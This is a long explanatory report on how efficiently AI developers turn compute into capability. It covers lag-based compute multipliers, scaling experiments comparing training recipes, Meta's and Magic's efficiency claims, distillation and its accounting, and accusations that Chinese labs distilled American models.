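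compute multiplier = rate^(months / 12)

The table applies this to several yearly rates, including both ends of Ho's 80% range.

| Yearly progress | 3-month lag | 6-month lag | 12-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 1.2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 | 1.7 | 3 |
| 4-fold | 1.4 | 2.0 | 4 |
| 10-fold | 1.8 | 3.2 | 10 |
| 50-fold | 2.7 | 7.1 | 50 |

Epoch AI estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek was about six months behind. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability by a factor of three to ten each year, a developer with that lag needs 1.7 to 3.2 times as much compute as the leader. A developer three months behind needs 1.3 to 1.8 times as much. These multiples are much smaller than the roughly tenfold difference in training compute between DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B.

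The months in the formula must be a lag in efficiency, but most published lags are in capability, which also depends on compute. For example, the ten best models that Ho, Denain and colleagues compared, which came from several companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of one another on their original scale. The frontier rose by 0.55 units a year, so the spread was about 4.4 months. If the lowest-ranked company was 4.4 months behind in both compute and recipe, its recipe was about 1.9 times less efficient at the paper's rate of sixfold a year. But if all the companies had used the same compute, the whole gap would come from their recipes, and 0.2 units would correspond to a 3.3-fold difference in efficiency, based on the paper's slope.

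A developer can lag in capability without lagging in efficiency. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the compute used in the largest training runs grows about fivefold a year. If algorithmic efficiency improves fourfold a year, the effective compute of the leading models grows 20-fold a year. At that rate, a model eight months behind the leaders, as CAISI estimated DeepSeek's V4-Pro to be, would have about 7.4 times less effective compute. A developer with an equally efficient training recipe but about a seventh of the leaders' compute would therefore be about eight months behind.

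Capability lags are even smaller between the leading models. In September 2026, Epoch AI found a two-point gap between GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which is less than two months of progress at the recent pace. The lag between their training recipes is unknown.

### Differences that a lag does not capture

The formula assumes that developers follow the same path of algorithmic progress at different times. It fits best where companies adopt one another's published methods, as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI do. Under this assumption, the gap in compute stays constant as long as the lag does.

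Algorithmic progress comes in jumps, so the gap between developers at any moment can be much larger or smaller than a steady rate implies. If efficiency improved steadily by tenfold a year, the four months between OpenAI's o1 preview and DeepSeek's R1 would correspond to a gap of about 2.2 times. But Epoch AI estimates that reasoning techniques alone saved about a factor of ten in pre-training compute. If the whole saving came at once, a company that adopted the techniques four months late would be a tenth as efficient for those four months and equally efficient afterward.

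Some differences between developers may last. Ho thinks most of the efficiency gains have come from better data, and reports that OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on it. Competitors can copy a published architecture within months but not a private dataset, so a company with better data may keep its advantage. Some companies also choose to use more training compute than necessary, as Meta did for its smaller Llama 3 models, and catching up with other companies' methods would not change that choice.

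A lag based on how quickly a company adopts new methods leaves out these differences, which belong in Whitfill's term for the developer's own advantage. They can add to the effect of the lag or cancel it. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed fourfold each year, a company that adopts every new method three months late needs about 1.4 times as much compute as the leader. If its data are also poor enough to double the compute it needs, the total is about 2.8 times, and adopting methods sooner would remove only the factor of 1.4.

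## Scaling experiments that compare training recipes directly

All the estimates so far start from finished models, whose developers chose how much compute to use and when to release them. In a scaling experiment, the researchers control the compute. They train a series of small models of increasing size under each recipe, fit a curve to each series, and read off how much compute each recipe needs for the same result. The ratio of these amounts for any two recipes is the compute multiplier.

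Researchers know how much compute each run in such an experiment used, and differences in release date or budget cannot distort the comparison. But large models are expensive to train, so researchers usually work at a tiny fraction of commercial scale and extrapolate. The result also depends on how carefully they tune each recipe. For example, the learning rate sets how far the optimiser moves the parameters at each step, and its best value changes with the recipe and the size of the model. Researchers who tune the new recipe well and the old one badly will overestimate the multiplier.

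### The Transformer and the LSTM

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* reports the most detailed public experiment of this kind. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues at MIT presented it at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026 and have since revised it. They investigated which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency that Ho and colleagues inferred from historical models in 2024.

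They mainly compare the Transformer, introduced in 2017, with the LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language before it. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and keeps a running summary. A Transformer can use all the earlier tokens directly as it processes each one. The researchers trained a plain LSTM, an early-style Transformer and a modern Transformer with four later changes. The models had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters, and the final experiments took three days on eight Nvidia V100 chips.

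They fitted each family of models with the same kind of curve:

loss − 1.9 = A × C^(−α)

Here 1.9 is the loss that no model can remove, C is training compute, and α sets how quickly the remaining loss shrinks as compute grows. The estimate of α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. The Transformer's curve is steeper, so the multiplier grows with the size of the run, by about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. It was 7.9 at the loss a Transformer reaches with about 1e15 FLOP and 29 at the loss it reaches with about 3e16 FLOP. Extrapolating the curves to 2017 compute budgets gives a multiplier of about 77.

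An improvement like this is scale-dependent, but most of the others the researchers tested were not. The early and modern Transformers had nearly parallel curves, with α of 0.089 and 0.093, and so did Transformers trained with two different optimisers.

A second scale-dependent improvement is a better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more text. Influential advice from 2020 was to put most of any extra compute into a larger model, but Hoffmann and colleagues showed in 2022 that the amount of text should grow about as fast as the model. The two rules work about equally well at 1e20 FLOP. By the formula in the MIT paper, the newer rule has a multiplier of 3.7 at 1.3e22 FLOP and about 18 at 1e24 FLOP.

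The researchers estimate a total gain since the LSTM of about 3,360-fold at 1.3e22 FLOP, which they take as a typical amount of training compute for a notable model in 2023. The move from the LSTM to the Transformer accounts for a factor of 352, the better division of compute for 3.7, and everything else for 2.6, including an assumed twofold gain from mixture-of-experts designs.

These totals are extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude more than the experiments used. The abstract presented at ICML gave a total of 6,930, about twice the figure in the revised paper. When the researchers varied the gap between the two values of α by 25% up or down, while keeping the curves matched to the measured loss at 1e16 FLOP, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The growth of the Transformer's advantage within the measured range is much better established than its size in 2023.

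The answer also depends on the researchers' choice of LSTM, which was a plain version that would have been available in 2012. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared Transformers with a newer relative of the LSTM across almost five orders of magnitude of compute, and found that the newer design needed less compute to reach every level of loss.

The largest factors in the MIT total mostly don't explain differences between today's developers, because the leading companies all build on the Transformer and have all known about the better division of compute since 2022. The remaining changes are smaller, and most gave less than a twofold gain each. If two current developers differ by a factor of ten, published changes to the Transformer's components are unlikely to be the reason. Data, a mixture-of-experts design or an unpublished method would be more likely explanations.

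The MIT experiments did not test the first two. The researchers cite a 2024 comparison in which most public web datasets were within a factor of three of one another in efficiency, although the best dataset had a tenfold advantage. For mixture of experts, they took a constant factor of two from earlier work, which may be too low. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, cites two studies with larger gains in its August 2026 essay *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, one sevenfold at 1e22 FLOP and the other 20-fold at 1e20 FLOP. The size of the gain differs between the studies, but in both it keeps growing with compute. If that is right, Meta's choice of a dense model for Llama 3.1 405B could account for most of the model's elevenfold gap with DeepSeek-V3.

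### How small improvements add up

In his essay on DeepSeek, Amodei writes that many of the improvements AI companies find have a compute multiplier of about 1.2, some reach 2, and a few very large ones reach 10. If the effects of these improvements multiply, ten small ones give a combined multiplier of 1.2^10, or about 6.2. A company could therefore build a large lead from improvements that are each minor.

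Improvements often overlap. Gundlach and colleagues multiplied the separate gains of all the changes between their LSTM and their modern Transformer and got a predicted gain of 21.7 times. When they made all the changes at once, the gain was 7.9 times, about two thirds of the prediction on a logarithmic scale. If ten improvements of 1.2 times each overlapped as much, their combined gain would be about 3.4 times instead of 6.2.

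An experiment that Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han published through the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2026 shows a similar shortfall. They took one public training recipe and one public dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models on combinations of them with up to 1e19 FLOP. They compared the models on ten fairly easy tests because a model's loss depends on which text it has to predict. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency over the six years, and better model recipes gave 3.7-fold. Together these should multiply to about 44-fold, but their combined figure of 1.57-fold a year compounds to only about 15-fold.

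Patel and Han's result suggests that developers differ more in their data than in their architectures, at least at small scale, and private data are harder for rivals to copy.

Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, examined whether small developers can benefit from the same improvements as large ones. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at any scale, and compute-dependent if it helps large models but does little for small ones or harms them. From published results, they estimated a multiplier of 20 to 50 for the Transformer and 7 to 11 for mixture of experts, both compute-dependent. The 11 comes from comparing the chip-hours used for DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, so it includes the effects of every other difference between the two companies. The compute-independent improvements had smaller multipliers, about 1.7 each.

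They then trained versions of GPT-2 with about 50 million and 110 million parameters for 50,000 steps each. The table gives the multiplier over an unmodified model of the same size. The first two changes reduce the computing resources attention needs, one by having its parallel parts share stored numbers and the other by letting each token draw on only some earlier tokens. Layer normalisation keeps the numbers inside the network within a stable range, and rotary embeddings give the model each token's position in the text.

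| Change | 50 million parameters | 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalisation | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary embeddings | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Last two together, plus a faster implementation of attention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

The first two changes harmed the smaller model but did almost no harm to the larger one, which fits the idea of a compute-dependent improvement. The multipliers for the larger model may be too low. With each change, it reached a lower final loss than the unmodified model, which should give a multiplier above 1 by the paper's definition.

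The changes in the lower rows had gains that barely overlapped when combined, but the gains shrank as the model grew. The combined multiplier fell from 3.48 to 1.80 when the model roughly doubled in size. The researchers class these changes as compute-independent because they helped at both sizes, even though the multipliers were not constant. The two sizes are too close together to show whether the decline continues, and the runs stopped long before the models had finished learning.

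### Meta's measurement of its own recipe

*Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) compares Meta's new training recipe with the one behind Llama 4, which Meta had released a year earlier, in April 2025, and which disappointed outside testers. Meta had spent nine months rebuilding its architecture, optimiser and data selection. To measure the improvement, it fitted a scaling law to a series of small models and compared the FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance. Meta reports that the new recipe needed "over an order of magnitude less compute" than that of Llama 4 Maverick, the middle-sized Llama 4 model, and was significantly more efficient than the leading base models available for comparison.

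Meta published few of the details needed to repeat the test. The text of the announcement does not include an exact multiplier, the sizes of the small models or the method Meta used to measure performance. *Life After Llama* notes that Meta also withheld the parameter count, architecture and training data at launch. Meta has since released some of this information. Sebastian Raschka's list of model architectures includes an open version of Muse Spark, dated October 2026, with 42 billion active parameters out of 816 billion. Calculating the training compute would also require the number of training tokens.

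Meta had good reason to want an impressive figure, because it had reorganised its AI work and needed to show that the change had paid off. It also had a credibility problem. *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026) reports that Meta had published Llama 4 scores from versions tuned for particular benchmarks and then released different ones. Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the results were "fudged a little bit". In the Muse Spark comparison, Meta controlled both sides and had more to gain from tuning the new recipe well than from getting the best out of the old one. However, a company needs accurate scaling experiments to plan its training runs, and a tenfold gain over a model that had gone badly is plausible.

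Outside tests confirm that Meta's models improved greatly, but they can't confirm the multiplier. Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Llama 4 Maverick at 18 on its index and Muse Spark at 52. Unlike Maverick, Muse Spark had reasoning training, so much of the rise came from post-training, which Meta's comparison leaves out. SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the chip and AI industries, found that Muse Spark trailed DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 on most benchmarks.

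Part of the tenfold gain Meta reports would be ordinary progress. The field would gain about 2.8-fold in nine months if it improves fourfold a year, or about 5.6-fold if it improves tenfold a year. If Meta's figure is right, the company therefore improved at least 1.8 to 3.5 times as much as one that kept pace with the field.

A paper from Magic, a startup that trains coding models, allows a rough estimate of how far behind Meta had been. *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) puts Muse Spark's recipe at 3.3 times the efficiency of Kimi K2's. That figure probably comes from Meta's comparison, since the paper's figure for K2's successor, Kimi K3 (2.5 times K2), matches the one in Moonshot's K3 announcement. If Muse Spark's recipe was also more than ten times as efficient as Maverick's, then K2's was at least three times as efficient as Maverick's. Moonshot released K2 three months after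 Llama 4. If efficiency improves fourfold a year, those three months account for a factor of 1.4, which leaves a gap of about twofold.

One of the world's richest developers probably needed about twice as much compute for the same capability as a much smaller Chinese company did at the same time, and possibly more. The richer developer then caught up quickly, and its 3.3-fold advantage over K2 after nine months is slightly larger than a fourfold yearly trend would produce.

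Meta caught up by hiring experts. Williams reports that it invested $14.3 billion in the data company Scale AI to hire its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, and had recruited more than 50 researchers by August 2025, including several from OpenAI. By the end of December, the new team had finished pre-training the model that seems to have become Muse Spark. Few developers could afford such a fast recovery, but it suggests that much of a company's efficiency depends on what its researchers know, and that they take this knowledge with them when they change employers.

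### One yardstick for several developers

Magic's experiment can also be used to compare other developers with each other. Magic trained models under its own recipe with between about 1e21 and 1.6e24 FLOP and fitted a curve to their loss on text kept out of the training data. It then placed four open-weight base models on the same graph and read off how much compute its recipe would need to match each one. Magic needed 15 to 127 times less compute than the other developers, depending on the model and the test. It matched DeepSeek-V4-Pro's loss on private code with about 48 times less compute.

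Magic is a startup that is hiring, so it has an interest in such a result, and it does not publish the parameter and token counts of its own models. The missing counts don't affect how the other four models compare with each other, since Magic measured all four against the same curve. The table gives each model's compute multiplier relative to V4-Pro, which is V4-Pro's figure divided by that model's figure.

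| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Private code | New research papers | Mathematical reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 9.7e24 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.5e24 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 1.8 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.0e24 | 1.5 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra | 6.6e24 | 1.0 | 1.3 | 8.5 |

V4-Flash and Kimi K2 used nearly the same compute, and their efficiency differs by at most a factor of 1.7 on each of the three tests. DeepSeek had nine more months than Moonshot to improve its recipe, yet K2 is ahead in mathematics. On code and research papers, all four models are within a factor of two of one another.

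Nemotron's result in mathematics is the exception. Magic built this test from solutions that Kimi K3 wrote, so the test may favour models trained on a lot of similar text. Magic notes in its footnotes that Nemotron does worse on ordinary benchmarks than expected from its loss, and attributes this to weaker post-training. A developer can therefore be ahead in pre-training and still release a weaker model.

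### Why a ratio from small models may not hold at the frontier

The table also shows that a multiplier can change with scale. V4-Flash and V4-Pro share a recipe, but Magic needed 29 times less compute than DeepSeek to match Flash on code and 48 times less to match Pro. The ratio grew by two thirds while DeepSeek's compute grew 3.8-fold from Flash to Pro. One possible reason is that DeepSeek trained both models on about the same amount of text and used almost all of the extra compute to make Pro larger.

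Scaling curves that look parallel in a small experiment can diverge over a long extrapolation. In the MIT study, the slopes (α) of the early and modern Transformers differ only slightly, at 0.089 and 0.093. If those values held, the modern version's advantage would double between 1e17 and 1e24 FLOP. The slopes of the Transformer and the LSTM differ far more. If the researchers had measured the Transformer's multiplier of 7.9 over the LSTM at 1e15 FLOP and assumed it was constant, they would have underestimated it by a factor of about 45 at the 2023 compute budget.

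A multiplier can also shrink as models get larger. Small models have little capacity, so they benefit from carefully filtered text. Large models can learn from a lot of mediocre text, and may run short of data if their developers filter too strictly. Patel and Han suspect that this makes their 12-fold gain from data smaller at the frontier. Forethought cites a study in which filtering helped less as compute grew, until it was best not to filter. Magic reports that many changes that help tiny models do nothing for large ones, and that it could remove some standard features without harming large models.

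Some of the most valuable changes show little benefit in small experiments because their purpose is to make large runs possible. As a run grows, parameter updates can become unstable, or the chips can run out of memory. Patel and Han argue that much of the work on model design since 2019 went into removing such obstacles, and that measuring the compute saved in runs of 1e19 FLOP misses most of its value. A company without these methods might look only slightly less efficient in a small test and then fail to complete a large run.

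Developers deal with this by testing at several sizes. For each change it considers, Magic trains three models spanning two orders of magnitude of compute, and keeps the change only if the fitted curve suggests it will help at scale. Every few weeks it also trains a model with a tenth of the compute of its largest runs. Meta describes Muse Spark as the first step on a "scaling ladder". According to Fortune (2026), each generation on the ladder validates the last before the company trains a larger one.

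This gives companies with a lot of compute an advantage in finding improvements as well as in using them. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a scale-dependent improvement may look modest, or even harmful, in a small model, so a developer without the compute for larger tests may reject it. The resulting gap in algorithmic efficiency would last until someone published the method or a researcher took it to another company.

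## Distillation, copied methods and compute left out of the count

Published compute totals for finished models are less complete than those in scaling experiments, where researchers count every operation behind each model. They usually cover one model's pre-training and post-training, and leave out the compute that other models used to write its training data or grade its answers. A developer that relies on such help looks more efficient than it is. Companies also save compute by copying methods that took rivals a lot of compute to find, and the copying company's total does not include that research.

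### Whose compute the totals include

Strictly defined, distillation trains a small "student" model to match the probabilities that a larger "teacher" model assigns to every possible next token. Many people also use the word for training on text that the teacher generated. Either way, developing the student depends on the compute used to train it, to train the teacher, and to run the teacher to produce the training material.

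A 2025 essay by Epoch AI and writers from Google DeepMind points out that policies typically count only the student's own training. One of its examples is DistilBERT, an early distilled model that kept 97% of the performance of its teacher, Google's BERT, with 40% fewer parameters, so it takes less compute to run. Training both models took 103% of BERT's training compute, but counting only DistilBERT's 3% makes it look more than 30 times as efficient as BERT.

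A comparison of training recipes has to include the teacher model, because a developer using the same recipe without a teacher would get a worse model. But there is no obvious way to divide the teacher's compute among its students, since one teacher may be used to train many students and also to serve customers.

Synthetic data raises the same problem. Microsoft trained its small model phi-4 partly on text that OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote, and generating that text took about 25% of phi-4's pre-training compute budget. The European Union's AI Act includes such compute in a model's total, but President Biden's executive order on AI, now revoked, did not, and neither do Epoch AI's estimates.

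Leaving out a quarter of the budget makes phi-4 look about 1.3 times as efficient. Epoch AI considers phi-4 a relatively extreme case, so the compute used to generate text can't explain a tenfold gap between developers. The compute used to train GPT-4o is probably a much larger omission, because phi-4 benefited from that training and Microsoft did not have to pay for it.

The compute used for reward models is harder to count. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers to each question, and training makes the better answers more likely. Sometimes a simple check can grade an answer, such as running a program to see whether it works. For other tasks the developer uses a reward model, which takes compute to train and more compute each time it grades an answer. A developer may generate and grade millions of answers this way. Epoch AI notes that regulators don't count this compute, although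 OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for their gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

### The high return on early reasoning training

Even a complete count of compute can mislead, because some operations may add much more capability than others. The 2025 essay compares GPT-4o with o1 at its highest reasoning setting. On GPQA Diamond, a carefully checked subset of the GPQA science questions, GPT-4o scored 48% and o1 scored 77%. On the hardest MATH problems, GPT-4o scored 50% and o1 scored 95%. Epoch AI estimates that o1's reasoning training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training, assuming that OpenAI built o1 on GPT-4o.

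Denain found that GPQA scores rise by about 12 points for each tenfold increase in compute. At that rate, 10% more pre-training would have added about half a point, and a 29-point gain would have taken roughly 260 times as much compute. This comparison overstates the benefit of reasoning training, because o1 also uses far more compute than GPT-4o to answer each question, and GPQA is the kind of test on which long reasoning helps most. Epoch AI estimates that the general gain is much smaller, equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute.

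DeepSeek's R1 offers better evidence, because DeepSeek published more about how it trained the model. In Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1*, the estimate starts from the number of training steps, about 8,000. Epoch AI assumed that at each step the model wrote 64 answers to each of 1,024 questions, at about 4,000 tokens an answer. That makes 2.1 trillion tokens. Each token takes about 8 operations per active parameter: four to generate it, because V3's attention design roughly doubles the usual two, and four for the backward pass. The total is:

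2.1e12 tokens × 3.7e10 active parameters × 8 ≈ 6e23 FLOP

This is about a fifth of V3's pre-training compute. Epoch AI estimated the cost at around $1 million. It warned that the weakest part of its estimate was the numbers of questions and answers, which it took from an earlier DeepSeek project.

DeepSeek later disclosed a much lower cost for R1. ITPro's *DeepSeek’s R1 model training costs pour cold water on big tech* puts it at $294,000, using 512 H800 chips and excluding the base model. DeepSeek's breakdown lists 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, a first version that learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone. It lists another 41,000 for R1 itself and 5,000 for preparing data.

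Based on the chip-hours, the estimate of 6e23 FLOP was too high. Even at peak 8-bit speed, an H800 would perform only about 5.5e23 operations in 101,000 hours. At the speed DeepSeek reached in V3's pre-training, it would perform about 1.2e23. At that same speed, all of R1's additional training would take about 1.8e23 FLOP, or roughly 5% of V3's pre-training compute instead of 20%. The true figure may be lower still, because chips usually run further below peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pre-training.

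With that 5% of compute, DeepSeek's score on AIME 2024, a difficult American mathematics contest for school students, rose from 39.2% with V3 to 79.8% with R1. GPQA rose from 59.1% to 71.5%. The score on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, rose only from 24.9% to 30.1%, and R1 was slightly worse than V3 at following formatting instructions. Reasoning training improves some skills with very little compute but does little for others.

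These results describe a period when reasoning training was new and small. According to the 2025 essay, compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to five-fold a year. At that pace, a developer whose reasoning training started at 10% of its pre-training compute would spend equal compute on both within five months. Epoch AI expected reasoning training to soon make up most of the training compute at the frontier.

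The share of training compute used outside pre-training in 2026 is uncertain, because the token counts that developers publish mostly cover pre-training. If that share grew as expected, a count based on pre-training alone now misses a large part of the total, and developers can no longer get a jump like the one from GPT-4o to o1 with 10% more compute.

### Inventing better methods with less compute

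Epoch AI asked in April 2026 whether developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute can make up the difference through efficiency. These smaller developers can invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both become twice as efficient, the tenfold gap remains.

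Small developers may be inventive because a shortage of chips pushes them towards methods that save compute, and because a failed experiment in a small run costs less than one in a large run. DeepSeek invented its compressed form of attention and the reinforcement-learning method behind R1.

Discovering new training methods also seems to take little compute. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 pre-training methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimates the compute behind the experiments that introduced each one. The experiments in the original Transformer paper used about 4e19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips. About half of the methods needed no more total compute than training GPT-2, and about half needed no more computing power than eight H100s provide.

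Barnett's figures leave out failed experiments, later tests at larger scale and methods that companies keep secret. Each omission makes the figures understate the compute needed for innovation. The compute used to develop new methods was also growing about 2.5-fold a year, excluding methods that needed almost none.

Epoch AI doubts that smaller developers innovate faster. The richest companies can test more ideas at larger scale and pay researchers more. Early-career researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for China's lower cost of living. Many of the most important advances, including modern language models, scaling laws and reasoning models, came from OpenAI and Google.

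### Copying what the leaders have found

Copying is faster because a follower often knows roughly how the leader reached the goal. An example from outside language models is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's model for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team that knew only the outlines of its design came close to reproducing it within seven months. The team's model, RoseTTAFold, scored 80.3% on the main accuracy measure, compared with 90.2% for AlphaFold 2. Epoch AI estimates that RoseTTAFold took 1.4e21 FLOP to train, about half as much as AlphaFold 2.

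Reasoning models spread even faster. Several companies followed OpenAI's o1 with their own reasoning models within months, sometimes using several times less compute. Epoch AI reports hearing that Anthropic reproduced the approach within about two weeks of OpenAI's announcement, but this is only word of mouth.

Leading companies also copy methods. Huan Sun, an AI researcher quoted in Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, thinks that almost all the 2025 work on reinforcement learning in language models "might have been inspired by R1 one way or another". Researchers also move between rich and poor developers in both directions. Once everyone adopts a method, the company that first saved compute with it loses that advantage.

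Copying also takes time and compute. A company that learned every detail of a rival's method on release day would still need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the rival would keep improving in the meantime. Epoch AI concludes that copying helps, but probably not enough to overcome a tenfold difference in compute.

### Training on a stronger model's answers

Distillation is the most promising of the three routes for a developer with little compute. When DeepSeek released R1, it also trained smaller models based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5, using about 800,000 examples, most of them generated by R1. The table shows Epoch AI's reported results in per cent.

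| Model | Active parameters | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (teacher) | 37 billion | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Qwen 32B student | 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen 14B student | 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Qwen 7B student | 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen 1.5B student | 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

The 7B student does as well on GPQA as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, which scored 49.0 and has ten times as many parameters. On MATH, the 1.5B student beats the 72B model by 83.9 to 80.0. Epoch AI estimates that distillation cut the pre-training compute needed for these scores several-fold on GPQA and by several orders of magnitude on MATH. The gain on MATH comes partly from specialisation, because DeepSeek built the 7B and 1.5B students on versions of Qwen that Alibaba had already trained for mathematics.

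DeepSeek also found that its 32B Qwen model did better after training on R1's answers than after reinforcement learning alone. With more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning and none of R1's answers, the model scored 47.0 on AIME and 55.0 on GPQA, compared with 72.6 and 62.1 for the distilled version.

The 32B student took about 2e21 FLOP to train counting only the distillation, 3.5e24 counting the base model as well, and 7e24 counting the teacher, R1, too. The distillation figure comes from about 4 billion tokens of training examples, which DeepSeek went through two or three times. The base model figure assumes that Alibaba trained it on as much text as Qwen2.5 72B. R1 took about another 3.5e24 FLOP. Counting only the distillation makes no sense as a measure of efficiency, but the 809-model study seems to count Nvidia's Minitron in a similar way.

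The gains are smaller across a broad range of tests. Epoch AI gives two examples:

- **Olmo 3**, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with six times fewer training tokens. Distillation was only one part of the recipe, so Epoch AI treats the sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
- **OpenAI's "mini" models** probably have several times fewer parameters than the models that taught them, judging by how fast they run. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, but the mini models do considerably worse on some benchmarks.

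Savings in tokens differ from savings in parameters, and neither converts neatly into FLOP. Epoch AI calls the evidence "patchy" and guesses that distillation cuts compute several-fold for broad capabilities, but probably not tenfold.

Distillation also has limits that the averages don't show. The table shows that students get worse as they shrink, and Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher kept the same range of abilities. Distilled models often do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, especially on factual recall. A leading company can also keep its best model private so that others can't distill it. A model probably still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task, and distillation can't replace the compute and engineering this takes.

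### The accusations against Chinese developers

If Chinese companies distilled American models without permission, some of their apparent efficiency came from compute that their rivals paid for. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. By Anthropic's count, MiniMax collected over 13 million, Moonshot over 3.4 million and DeepSeek over 150,000. Anthropic also says DeepSeek had Claude grade answers, as a reward model would. It argues that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on American models.

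Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, suggests that an exchange might contain about 10,000 tokens. At that length, MiniMax could have gathered around 100 billion tokens, which Lambert thinks could "meaningfully improve" a model's post-training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to only about 1.5 billion tokens, less than half of the roughly 4 billion used to train the Qwen students.

Anthropic made larger accusations in September 2026. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributes more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, more than 23 million to Moonshot, and over 12 million in two weeks of July to DeepSeek. It also names Zhipu AI, Xiaomi, SenseTime and MiniMax. Anthropic reports that fewer exchanges than these significantly improved a model in its own experiments, but it doesn't publish the size of the improvement. At the end of September,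 OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

None of the three companies accused in February had responded publicly when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. A spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce has since called similar allegations by American agencies groundless and described distillation as a common, neutral technique that American companies use too (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). In July, Beijing had accused American companies of training on Chinese models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

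Some independent researchers are also sceptical. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that after American officials claimed Moonshot had used distillation to make the model, some researchers pointed to a lack of evidence and to the model's technical innovations. Anthropic has an interest in the dispute as well, because the export controls it supports look less effective if Chinese companies can overcome them through innovation. But Anthropic has detailed records of how people use Claude that outsiders can't see.

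Proof that a company collected exchanges would not show how much those exchanges improved its models. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) similarly notes that the public disclosures don't measure the role of distillation in China's AI sector. Indirect signs are weak evidence. GLM-5, for example, often identifies itself as Claude, but it could have learned to do so from AI-written text on the web.

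The comparison of DeepSeek-V3 with Llama 3.1 405B largely holds despite these accusations. The two base models were about equally good at predicting text before post-training, so training on another model's answers during post-training can't explain DeepSeek's elevenfold saving in pre-training. V3 also came out more than a year before Anthropic's first accusation. OpenAI researchers reportedly suspected that DeepSeek had used their models' outputs to train R1. DeepSeek has shown that its method can work without them. It applied reinforcement learning to a 7B mathematics model that Alibaba had released before o1 existed, and the model's AIME score reached 22.3%, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's finished version. This doesn't rule out that R1's training data contained some of OpenAI's text.

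The models of 2026 are harder to judge. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu AI are all accused of distillation, so any distillation would distort comparisons among the three less than comparisons between them and American companies. If it cut the training compute each of them needed by a factor of three, their efficiency relative to one another would look the same, but each would look about three times more efficient relative to Anthropic than it is.

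### The research compute behind an efficient recipe

Final training runs account for only a small part of the compute that companies use to develop models. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) compared OpenAI with two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. The spending periods differ slightly, but each covers about a year between 2024 and 2025.

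| Company | Spending on research and development compute | Share for final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Zhipu AI | $216 million | 12.3% |

The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. For every dollar OpenAI spent on final runs, it spent more than nine on this other work. Zhipu AI spent about seven and MiniMax between three and four. These figures are estimates with wide margins of error, and they measure money rather than FLOP. Experiments use chips less fully than final runs do, so research's share of FLOP is probably smaller than its share of spending.

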